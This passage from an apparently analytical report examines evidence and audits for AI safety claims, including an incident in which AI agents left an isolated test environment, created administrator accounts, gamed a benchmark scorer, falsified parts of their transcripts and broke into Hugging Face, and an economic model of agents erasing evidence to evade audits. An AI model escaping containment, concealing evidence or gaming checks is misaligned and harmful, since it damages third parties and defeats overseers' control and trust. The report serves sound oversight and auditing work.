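The score for each property is the share of required items that the log contains and links to the decision. Permission, for example, requires the requested action, the verdict, the rule and the authority behind it, so a log with only the action and the verdict scores 0.5. The main score is the lowest among the properties the claim depends on, so a log that scores 0 on one of them gets 0 even if it scores 1 on the other seven.

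The software that Solozobov released is simpler. It checks twelve fields, gives each 1, 0.5 or 0, and takes the average, so a strong field can make up for a weak one. Solozobov ran it on four existing records:

| Record | Score | Some of the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Public session of a coding agent | 0.458 | Nothing identifies a scorer or monitor |
| Public session of a web-research agent | 0.458 | No full record of messages and tool calls |
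| Log from the Inspect harness, using a mock model | 0.667 | The exact model version, and what a rerun would need |
| Invented log in Inspect's style | 0.833 | Evidence from a rerun under different conditions |

The two public sessions have the same score but different gaps, so a reader needs the list of gaps as well as the score. None of the four records received the top verdict, "sufficient for named decision", and none met the software's conditions for rerunning a decision with, for example, a different permission.

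Solozobov also compared two invented records of the same conversation about a bill, both marked as successful. The bare version scored 0.542. Adding the exact model version, the scorer, the monitor and its scores raised the score to 0.667. A release check that requires a named scorer or monitor blocked the bare version and passed the fuller one.

Another check verifies that a monitor has scored every risky step. In an invented payments example, a named monitor had scored only one of three such steps, missing a transfer and a deletion, so the check blocked the release. Software like this could automate much of the completeness test for safeguards, provided the record lists every risky step.

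These results are too few to establish how good evaluation logs usually are. Inspect was the only real harness tested. The software can also read files from ControlArena, a harness for testing control measures, but Solozobov tried this only on an invented file. Solozobov alone chose which items count as required, and up to two of the twelve fields get credit for information that doesn't come from the log. The metric does not measure truth, so a log could score 1 and support a false claim. At this stage, the metric's list of fields is probably more useful to an evaluator than its scores, because it can serve as a checklist of what to save before a test begins.

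### Rare audits and erasable evidence

Nobody can read every transcript, so a developer may prefer to audit a few at random and penalise any misconduct it finds. For an AI agent, the penalty would be part of the objective that the developer trains it to pursue. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, use an economic model to work out when this would deter an agent that can hide what it did. In their model, rare audits deter every type of agent under three conditions:

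- The evidence of a violation survives the agent's attempts to conceal it.
- The agent can't find out before it acts how the random draw of audits will turn out.
- The developer can make the penalty as large as necessary, and is not limited to withholding the reward for the task.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. An agent gains 10 points by breaking a rule and loses 1,000 if an audit finds evidence of it. The agent loses 4 points by hiding some of the evidence, or 8 by erasing all of it.

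| What the agent does | Gain after the cost of hiding | Chance that an audit finds evidence | Audit rate that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule openly | 10 | 100% | 1% |
| Hides some evidence | 6 | 20% | 3% |
| Erases all evidence | 2 | 0% | None |

If the agent can't erase everything, auditing 3% of tasks is enough to cancel its gain from hiding some of the evidence, because the expected penalty is 3% × 20% × 1,000 = 6. Even auditing every task with a penalty of a million would fail if the agent can erase everything, because the audits would find nothing.

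More auditing can also make violations harder to catch. At an audit rate of 0.4%, the agent does best by breaking the rule openly, and the developer catches it 0.4% of the time. At 1%, the agent does better by hiding some of the evidence, and the developer catches it only 0.2% of the time. Gans and Holden prove that more auditing can lower the catch rate among agents that still break the rules, even as it deters others. A drop in detected violations could therefore mean that agents are breaking fewer rules or that they are hiding more of the evidence.

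Gans and Holden conclude that when an agent loses little by erasing the evidence, the developer must improve the evidence, make the agent lose more by concealing it, or reduce the gain from breaking the rule. In the illustration, a developer could make the agent lose 11 points instead of 8 for erasing everything, or give it 3 points for stopping honestly when it can't do the task within the rules. Keeping the audits secret also matters, because if the agent can spend resources to learn which tasks will be audited, the developer must audit at some minimum rate, however large the penalty.

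A tamper-evident log with outside witnesses helps meet the condition about evidence. An agent may still be able to delete an entry, but the deletion leaves a mismatch, which the developer can treat as a violation in itself. This works only for events that reach the log, so an agent that can keep an action out of it can in effect erase the evidence.

Gans and Holden assume that an agent weighs gains against penalties and knows the odds of an audit. They acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change how an AI agent ranks its options, and that the agent may give up nothing by concealing evidence if it uses the developer's resources to do so. Their result is therefore better support for worrying about erasable evidence than for relying on rare audits.

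### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after its sale, and monitor it in use. Certain biometric systems must also record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

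Article 19 requires providers to keep any of these logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (activemind.legal, *Article 19*). That minimum may be too short for a safety case that relies on a test from the previous year.

Neither article mentions hashes, signatures or any other protection against alteration. A provider could apparently satisfy both with an ordinary database that its own staff can edit. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* argues that the Act in effect demands records that a stranger can verify without trusting the operator. Such records would be far more useful in a dispute, but this reading goes beyond Article 12's wording, and the paper's author develops a tool for producing them.

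These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set two start dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as some recruitment software
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as some medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order the operators it supervises to keep any data the office considers necessary for checking compliance.

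Technical standards could later add protection against tampering. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, reports that only one planned standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and the rest were still under development.

Article 12 applies to high-risk systems, so it doesn't directly cover the logs of a developer's tests on a general-purpose model. A developer that complies fully may therefore have no tamper-evident record of the evaluations in its safety case.

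### Privacy, cost and leaks

Complete logs of how people use a model will contain medical details, trade secrets and other private information. A log that nobody can alter seems to conflict with a person's right to have their data deleted. A developer can resolve much of this conflict by putting only hashes in the permanent log and keeping the transcripts in a separate encrypted store. When the developer deletes a transcript, its hash remains and the rest of the log still passes every check. The software should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, and the developer should delete that number along with the transcript. Otherwise someone could recover a short entry by guessing, for instance by hashing "approved" and "refused" to see which one matches.

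After an entry is deleted, a reviewer can still confirm that it once existed but can't read it as evidence. The developer therefore needs to decide how long each safety claim will depend on its transcripts and keep them for that long where the law allows. Transcripts of capability tests are easier to keep than records of everyday use because the tests rarely need real people's data.

The cost of storage is a weaker objection. A million transcripts of one megabyte each take up a terabyte, which would cost about $20 a month to store at an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte a month. A billion would cost about $20,000 a month. Kao estimates that a million of the protective records would add only a few gigabytes. Sending hashes to an outside service can cost more if the developer does it for every event. Kao reports that batching routine events cuts this cost by a factor of 10 to 100, and suggests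 sending hashes one at a time only for high-stakes decisions.

Leaks are a more serious concern, because transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities may contain working attack code or instructions for making a pathogen, and a complete archive would be valuable to a thief. Merkle trees let a developer limit how much outsiders see. The developer first gives the reviewer the root for 10,000 transcripts, and the reviewer picks 300 at random. The developer must produce those 300 with proofs that they belong to the tree, and can't substitute cleaner ones because the root is already fixed. If 1% of the transcripts contain a problem that the reviewer would recognise, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. If only ten of the 10,000 do, the chance falls to about 26%.

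Restricting access to transcripts can also slow an urgent investigation, as Anthropic's privacy controls did during its serving faults in 2025. A developer can reduce the delay by agreeing in advance who may open transcripts in an emergency and logging each time they do.

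## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests inside OpenAI left their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The incident affected access, change control, the harness, training and logs. OpenAI published the fullest account, a technical report, on 26 August. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation the same day.

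### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task is a capture-the-flag exercise in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified security flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a package server inside OpenAI's research network. Many agents shared this server, which could reach the internet.

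Agents found ways to leave messages for each other on the server and to reach the internet through it. Most ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

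| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to suspicious network activity by agents in an ExploitGym run |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the package server unavailable |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume on a rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system |
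| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover what the agents were doing |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Such tampering could have affected evaluators elsewhere who download models and benchmarks from the site.

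### Access and unauthorised changes

Many research workloads used the same credential for the package server. On 26 June, agents combined it with a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but agents found other ways in. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, which a review limited to employees' accounts would have missed.

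Agents also installed plug-ins on the server and changed its configuration, starting on 26 June. Responders found these changes on 5 July while investigating the outage. Rebuilding the server removed them, but agents regained administrator rights on 13 July. On 19 July, a different internal model in a separate evaluation also gained administrator rights, using material that earlier agents had left in the server's storage. Because one model's test changed the conditions of another's, the configuration record for a test should include any shared service the model can reach.

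### What happened to the scores

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to derive flags without breaking into the target programs. But the benchmark's public documentation describes a second check, on whether the agent used the intended flaw, and agents looked for ways to get past it.

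In its first account, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. But Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents gained nothing from this because OpenAI's own scorer did not run the second check.

A correct flag was therefore poor evidence of the skill the benchmark was meant to measure. Wijk and colleagues report the benchmark developers' estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. If the same share of tasks is impossible to solve as intended, that is at least 269 tasks, yet only 198 had never been solved by any model. So models must have found the flag another way on at least 71 tasks. They might have used a different flaw, which still takes skill, or a shortcut that takes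 much less.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own tasks to gain information for the group, and several crashed or ended their own runs. A failure in one of these runs is not evidence that the model was unable to solve the task.

Agents also replaced a trusted benchmark image in the server's cache with one they controlled. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any workload loaded or ran the new image. If a workload had done so, an agent could have broken into a target that other agents had prepared for it, and the success might have looked genuine.

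On 19 July, agents took over the connection points for a live exercise in the evaluation environment. About half an hour later, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents solved an intended challenge and captured its flag. An auditor would want evidence that the takeover had not affected this result.

### A model trained under the wrong conditions

The research model behind most of the attack had been trained while the message board and unintended internet access were available. OpenAI later reviewed the model's written reasoning from one training run and found that probing of infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both increased as the run went on. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, which reinforced it. For example, an agent asked to recreate a software library gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded.

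For many of the training tasks, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. Even an accurate record of the settings would therefore have misrepresented how the model was trained. To detect the problem, an assessor would also have needed network records or transcripts.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of this model on 25 July, and stopped work on models derived from it. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the model had influenced products indirectly, for instance by generating training data for another model. An auditor would need to know this before relying on the training records of later models.

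### What investigators could reconstruct

On 5 July, responders preserved the storage of the compromised server before rebuilding it. On 20 July, OpenAI copied the area of the rebuilt server that agents had used as their main message board. Wijk and colleagues analysed 1.2 million entries from this copy and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The researchers could identify the agent that started the board, follow assignments from one agent to another and see when the group turned to Hugging Face.

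The investigators also tested whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, however, so the dataset contained only a little over 90% of that activity. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

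The integrity of the records is less certain. Agents had gained administrator access to systems running the package server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the messages but can't rule it out. Regular hashes of the board, stored outside the network, could have shown whether they did. Some agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. OpenAI found no effect on the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found small false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts. Gans and Holden point out that evidence of the main violation nevertheless survived the known attempts to alter it.

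The strongest corroboration came from Hugging Face, which kept its own records and, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), reconstructed more than 17,000 events. During its own response, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI later found among the agents' files. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside storage account that the agents used. The two companies' records support each other because OpenAI did not produce both sets.

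### Why early alerts did not stop the runs

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed disallowed internet access. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They fixed its known weaknesses and rebuilt it, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

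Staff had detected each of these problems but had not told people who would have acted on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the problems as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) puts the delay between the first sighting of unauthorised internet access and public disclosure at about eight weeks. Even on 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs.

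OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But it improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence about how well the monitors would catch a different kind of incident.

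### Limits of the outside review

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could not query the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and they had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI gave them further datasets when they asked, and they interviewed nine of its researchers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) also identifies limited access and capacity as the review's main constraints.

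Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

The agreed scope ran from 26 June to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. Their work therefore supports the account of how the agents behaved, but not OpenAI's finding that no workload ran the replaced image. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings in the technical report, but as an adviser to OpenAI.

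### Which claims an auditor would still accept

An auditor would need to consider separately each claim that relies on these evaluations:

| Claim | Likely decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running these models can break into real, defended systems | Accept | Hugging Face's records support it independently of the scorer |
| A model solved a certain share of tasks as intended | Retest | The scorer checked only the flag, and agents helped each other |
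| A model lacked the ability to solve a task | Retest | Agents abandoned tasks or damaged their own runs, and some tasks were impossible |
| Each agent worked alone and without internet access | Reject for the affected runs | Messages and network records contradict it |
| No workload ran the replaced image | Check further | OpenAI's finding depends on records from a compromised environment |

The incident is also a rebutting defeater for any broad claim that these models lack dangerous cyber abilities, and a developer can reject that claim without a new score. But hundreds of agents carried out the attack together, so it doesn't establish what one agent could have done alone.

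The doubt also applies to evaluations other than ExploitGym and to the months before July. Agents first wrote an unauthorised file to the package server on 20 April, and first used the server to reach the internet on 26 May. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked research workloads from using the server. An auditor would therefore start with every evaluation that had access to the server during those three months.

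Many of those scores may still be usable. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations, and only about 1,200 used the main message board. OpenAI could search the remaining transcripts for unauthorised use of the server and compare the hash of each loaded image with that of an approved copy. These checks would provide compensating evidence for the runs that passed them, if the transcripts and loading records were reliable. Searching only for use of the main board would not be enough, because agents also communicated through other parts of the server and outside services.

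### Missing controls and planned remedies

OpenAI attributes part of the problem to the environment's lack of protections that its public products had. These included filters for dangerous cyber requests, standing prompts instructing a model to stay within its task, and "auto-review", in which a second model checks commands that need extra permissions. In preliminary tests after the incident, the production prompt and agent software reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

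The evaluations ran without filters, which would have defeated the purpose of the test, so they needed strong isolation and monitoring to compensate. Monitors that only read transcripts and alert staff would not have lowered the scores.

OpenAI plans changes in four areas:

- **Isolation.** High-risk code will run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI will isolate, restrict or replace shared services.
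- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors will read the reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If responders to a severe alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- **Training.** Models will earn rewards for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and will learn to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.
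- **Incident response.** New rules will specify when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The last change addresses the decision on 27 June most directly. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recommends keeping shared services out of test environments, because a rule against using them failed. Its test recreated the message board offline, so it could not recreate the agents' escape.

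An auditor would treat these plans as evidence of how the controls are designed and ask for records showing that they operate. For the 30-minute rule, the records could list every severe alert over several months and when staff paused the activity or established that the alert was false. OpenAI's plan does not mention re-examining capability scores from the affected period or making evaluation logs tamper-evident.

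In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also reports testing whether its next model behaves better. Researchers added a second flag to some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, placing it in nearby infrastructure that agents were not supposed to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this infrastructure in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services.

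In a different test using simulated systems, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra still attacked targets outside its task. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited it. Better behaviour in a new model therefore does not replace isolation or correct the older models' scores.

### What one incident cannot show about other developers

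*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* cautions that the public accounts do not show how often such incidents occur, how likely an agent is to escape or which developer's models are safer. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs that might have had internet access and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. That rate counts only incidents Anthropic recognised, and the public accounts give no comparable rate for OpenAI. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Meta has also disclosed misconduct by its AI systems.

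Similar incidents can have different causes. In a UK AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet, which evaluators had let it access. OpenAI reports that unclear instructions about internet use may have contributed. In the ExploitGym runs, agents reached the internet through flaws in a service that was supposed to restrict their access. Clearer instructions might have helped in the first case, but the second also required better isolation.

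Other developers may use different package servers, permissions and monitors, so their systems wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way as OpenAI's. A lack of reported incidents doesn't show that a developer's controls work, because its agents may leave their environment without triggering an alert. In this incident, Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

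## Independent checks on the infrastructure

Hugging Face's records were valuable in July because they did not come from OpenAI. Most evaluations leave no records at another company, so readers of a safety case usually have to rely on the developer's account of what happened on its servers. They would rely on that account less if independent assessors inspected the systems, or if each result came with a technical proof that outsiders could check.

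### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, the auditor accepts less from the company without checking.

- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. This matches the best current practice.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses the company as a whole.
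- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the findings.

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Access should grow with the level, and can include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. For the "3 of 40" result, the levels could translate into evidence like this:

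| Assumption | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 and AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights were under control | The company's description of its security | Access lists and approval logs that the auditor samples | Hashes from hardware that the company can't tamper with |
| The tested configuration is the one in use | A configuration record from the company | Records that the auditor exports from both systems | Continuous proof from every server in use |
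| The harness measured what it reports | The company's summary of its own checks | Known-answer tests and planted faults that the auditor chooses | The auditor's own harness, on machines the auditor controls |
| The log is complete and unaltered | Transcripts that the company supplies | Logs that the auditor compares with computing records | Logs with outside witnesses, and an account of all the company's computing |

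Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilots to change this. An auditor who has to allow for deception can't accept a log that the company exported, or a hash that the company's own software computed. The auditor also has to establish that the company has no hidden model, computing cluster or second set of logs, which is much harder than checking what it discloses. In this respect, AAL-4 would go beyond a financial audit, which offers reasonable assurance and can miss a well-hidden fraud.

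### Assessors inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside assessors get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Regulators have long used on-site inspection for nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. Most outside evaluators of AI have tested models remotely through the developer's interface, so they can't see how the developer stores weights or keeps logs.

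METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. The second embedded assessment was the review at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Assessors should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer should give a reason whenever it refuses a request. The developer may redact sensitive information from a report, but the assessors should state whether a redaction mattered to their conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or a similar body.

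More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed a similar set of conditions, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It adds that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and that their funding should be secure even if they reach unflattering conclusions.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and both announced arrangements that autumn.

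| | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff, with SecureBio and Accenture on narrower terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and workspace | The resources each assessment needs, such as saved versions of models, source code and monitoring systems |
| Scope | METR's assessments of risk at the company | Agreed questions, mainly about alignment and safeguards in training and internal use |
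| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can have confidential information redacted |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their findings, and OpenAI can ask for a delay |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) confirms that METR can publish without the company's consent, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that the company can still make redactions.

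OpenAI divides the work into separate pilots, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies scheming, will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals.

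*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which are more detailed than most. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls this freedom to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential.

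The rule on attestation has some merit, because asking staff is the weakest way to test a control and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. But the rule also lets the company keep an employee's candid warning out of the report if the assessors can't find other evidence for it.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A month before OpenAI's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what evaluators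 could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

Redactions don't always affect a report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. This statement lets readers judge how far to rely on a report whose evidence they can't see in full.

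### What embedded assessors could vouch for

At OpenAI, Transluce could report on whether one group of evaluations measures what it should. METR's access includes transcripts, monitoring records and saved versions of the model from the training run, so it could report how much misbehaviour the monitors missed during that run. Neither assessment would support a claim that no insider can copy the weights, that customers get the tested configuration, or that administrators can't rewrite the logs of a cyber evaluation. Charnock and colleagues also leave weight security to later assessments.

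METR's wider access at Anthropic could let it check more claims about the infrastructure, but six people can't check them all. A published report supports such a claim only if it names the control, the records the assessors tested and the period covered.

Assessors who work on the company's computers also read its logs through the company's software. They can reduce this dependence by choosing their own samples and comparing them with a record that the company can't edit, such as a cloud bill. They could also rerun part of a test. If someone had altered 5% of the 1,200 model calls in the cyber test, a random sample of 60 calls would include at least one altered call about 96% of the time. The assessors would need to fix the randomness settings and allow for small differences between chips, or unaltered answers might not match.

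### An evaluation in attested hardware

An attestation is a signed statement, often produced by hardware, of which software and data a computation used. Many modern processors can create a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. Chips for running large models can offer the same protection. With these, a developer and an evaluator could run the cyber test without showing each other the weights or the exercises:

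1. Agreeing on the software. Both sides review the harness and serving software and record their hash. The developer records a hash of the weights, and the evaluator records one of the exercises.
2. Measuring. When the sealed environment starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. Programs that run later can't erase this measurement.
3. Signing. The software inside creates a new pair of keys. The processor signs the measurement, the new public key and a random number from the evaluator, using a private key that is unique to the chip.
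4. Checking the environment. Both sides check that the signature traces back to the chip's maker, that the measurement matches the agreed software, and that the random number is theirs. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old statement.
5. Sending the secrets. The developer encrypts the weights, and the evaluator the exercises, so that only the software in the sealed environment can decrypt them.
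6. Running the test. The software checks both hashes, runs the forty exercises and signs a certificate with the hashes, the settings, the score and the final hash of the log.
7. Using the certificate. A reviewer checks its signature and compares the hash of the weights with the one in the safety case. If the servers that customers use also produce attestations, the reviewer can compare those too.

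In 2025, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of this kind, *Attestable Audits*, and ran standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model. Cyber exercises are harder to protect because the agent also needs a practice machine. If that machine is outside the sealed environment, the developer could crash it, and the certificate would accurately record the resulting failures.

The certificate supports the assumption about weights for the duration of the test. It also supports the assumption about configuration if the deployed servers attest as well. Like any signature, it doesn't show that the harness measured what it reports.

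A developer could also run the test repeatedly and publish only the most favorable certificate. Suppose a model solves each exercise 35% of the time, and so averages 14 of the 40. It would score below the threshold of ten on about 6% of runs, but ten runs would produce at least one such score about 49% of the time. The evaluator can prevent this by issuing a numbered permission for each run and publishing how many it issued.

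Everyone still has to trust the hardware maker to protect its keys and design the chip properly, and to trust whoever has physical access to the server. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads a server's memory traffic using equipment that costs less than $1,000. It extracted keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors, which would let an attacker forge attestations. The attack needs physical access, which a developer has in its own data centre, so an evaluator worried about deliberate fraud should run the test on premises the developer doesn't control.

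### Zero-knowledge proofs of results

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs, which here are the model's weights. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the developer's hardware.

Such proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C. A reviewer can pick a random column of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. Take these two matrices, written row by row:

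A = (1, 2; 3, 4) and B = (5, 6; 7, 8)

The true product is (19, 22; 43, 50), but the developer reports a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r is (2, 3), then B × r is (28, 38), and A × (B × r) is (104, 236). C × r is (104, 239), so the reviewer can tell that C is wrong. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a trillion steps, while this check takes about 300 million. A false product will almost never pass if the reviewer draws r from a large range after the developer has fixed C.

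This simple check reveals the matrices. A zero-knowledge system hides them and covers the whole model:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash: it fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. Software translates the model into additions and multiplications of whole numbers, with tables for operations that don't fit this form.
3. The developer runs the model on the test and commits to the intermediate results.
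4. The software derives random challenges from those commitments, so the developer can't choose them, and combines the masked answers into a proof.
5. The reviewer checks the proof against the commitment, the test questions and the reported answers.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate proofs. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, a system that proved one full pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per call, proving the 1,200 calls in the cyber test would take one such system 300 hours, or twelve and a half days. A larger model would take longer, though faster methods or more machines would cut the time.

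The proof also covers only the translated calculation, so it won't show that the practice machine worked unless the developer also proves that machine's operation. Rounding the weights to whole numbers creates a slightly different version from the one customers use, so a model near a threshold would need a separate comparison of the two. To show that a deployed service uses the committed weights, the developer would have to prove at least a random sample of the service's answers to customers.

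Neither technology helps if the test is poor. A developer that picks forty easy exercises to show that a safeguard works, or forty broken ones to show that a model lacks a capability, can still prove the resulting score. The evaluator should therefore choose the exercises and keep them secret until the developer has committed to the weights.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models. Charnock and colleagues quote an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter that requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The Code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to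 be safe, and for developers that search for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. An outside team could test a model thoroughly enough to meet the requirement and still learn little about who can edit the developer's logs.

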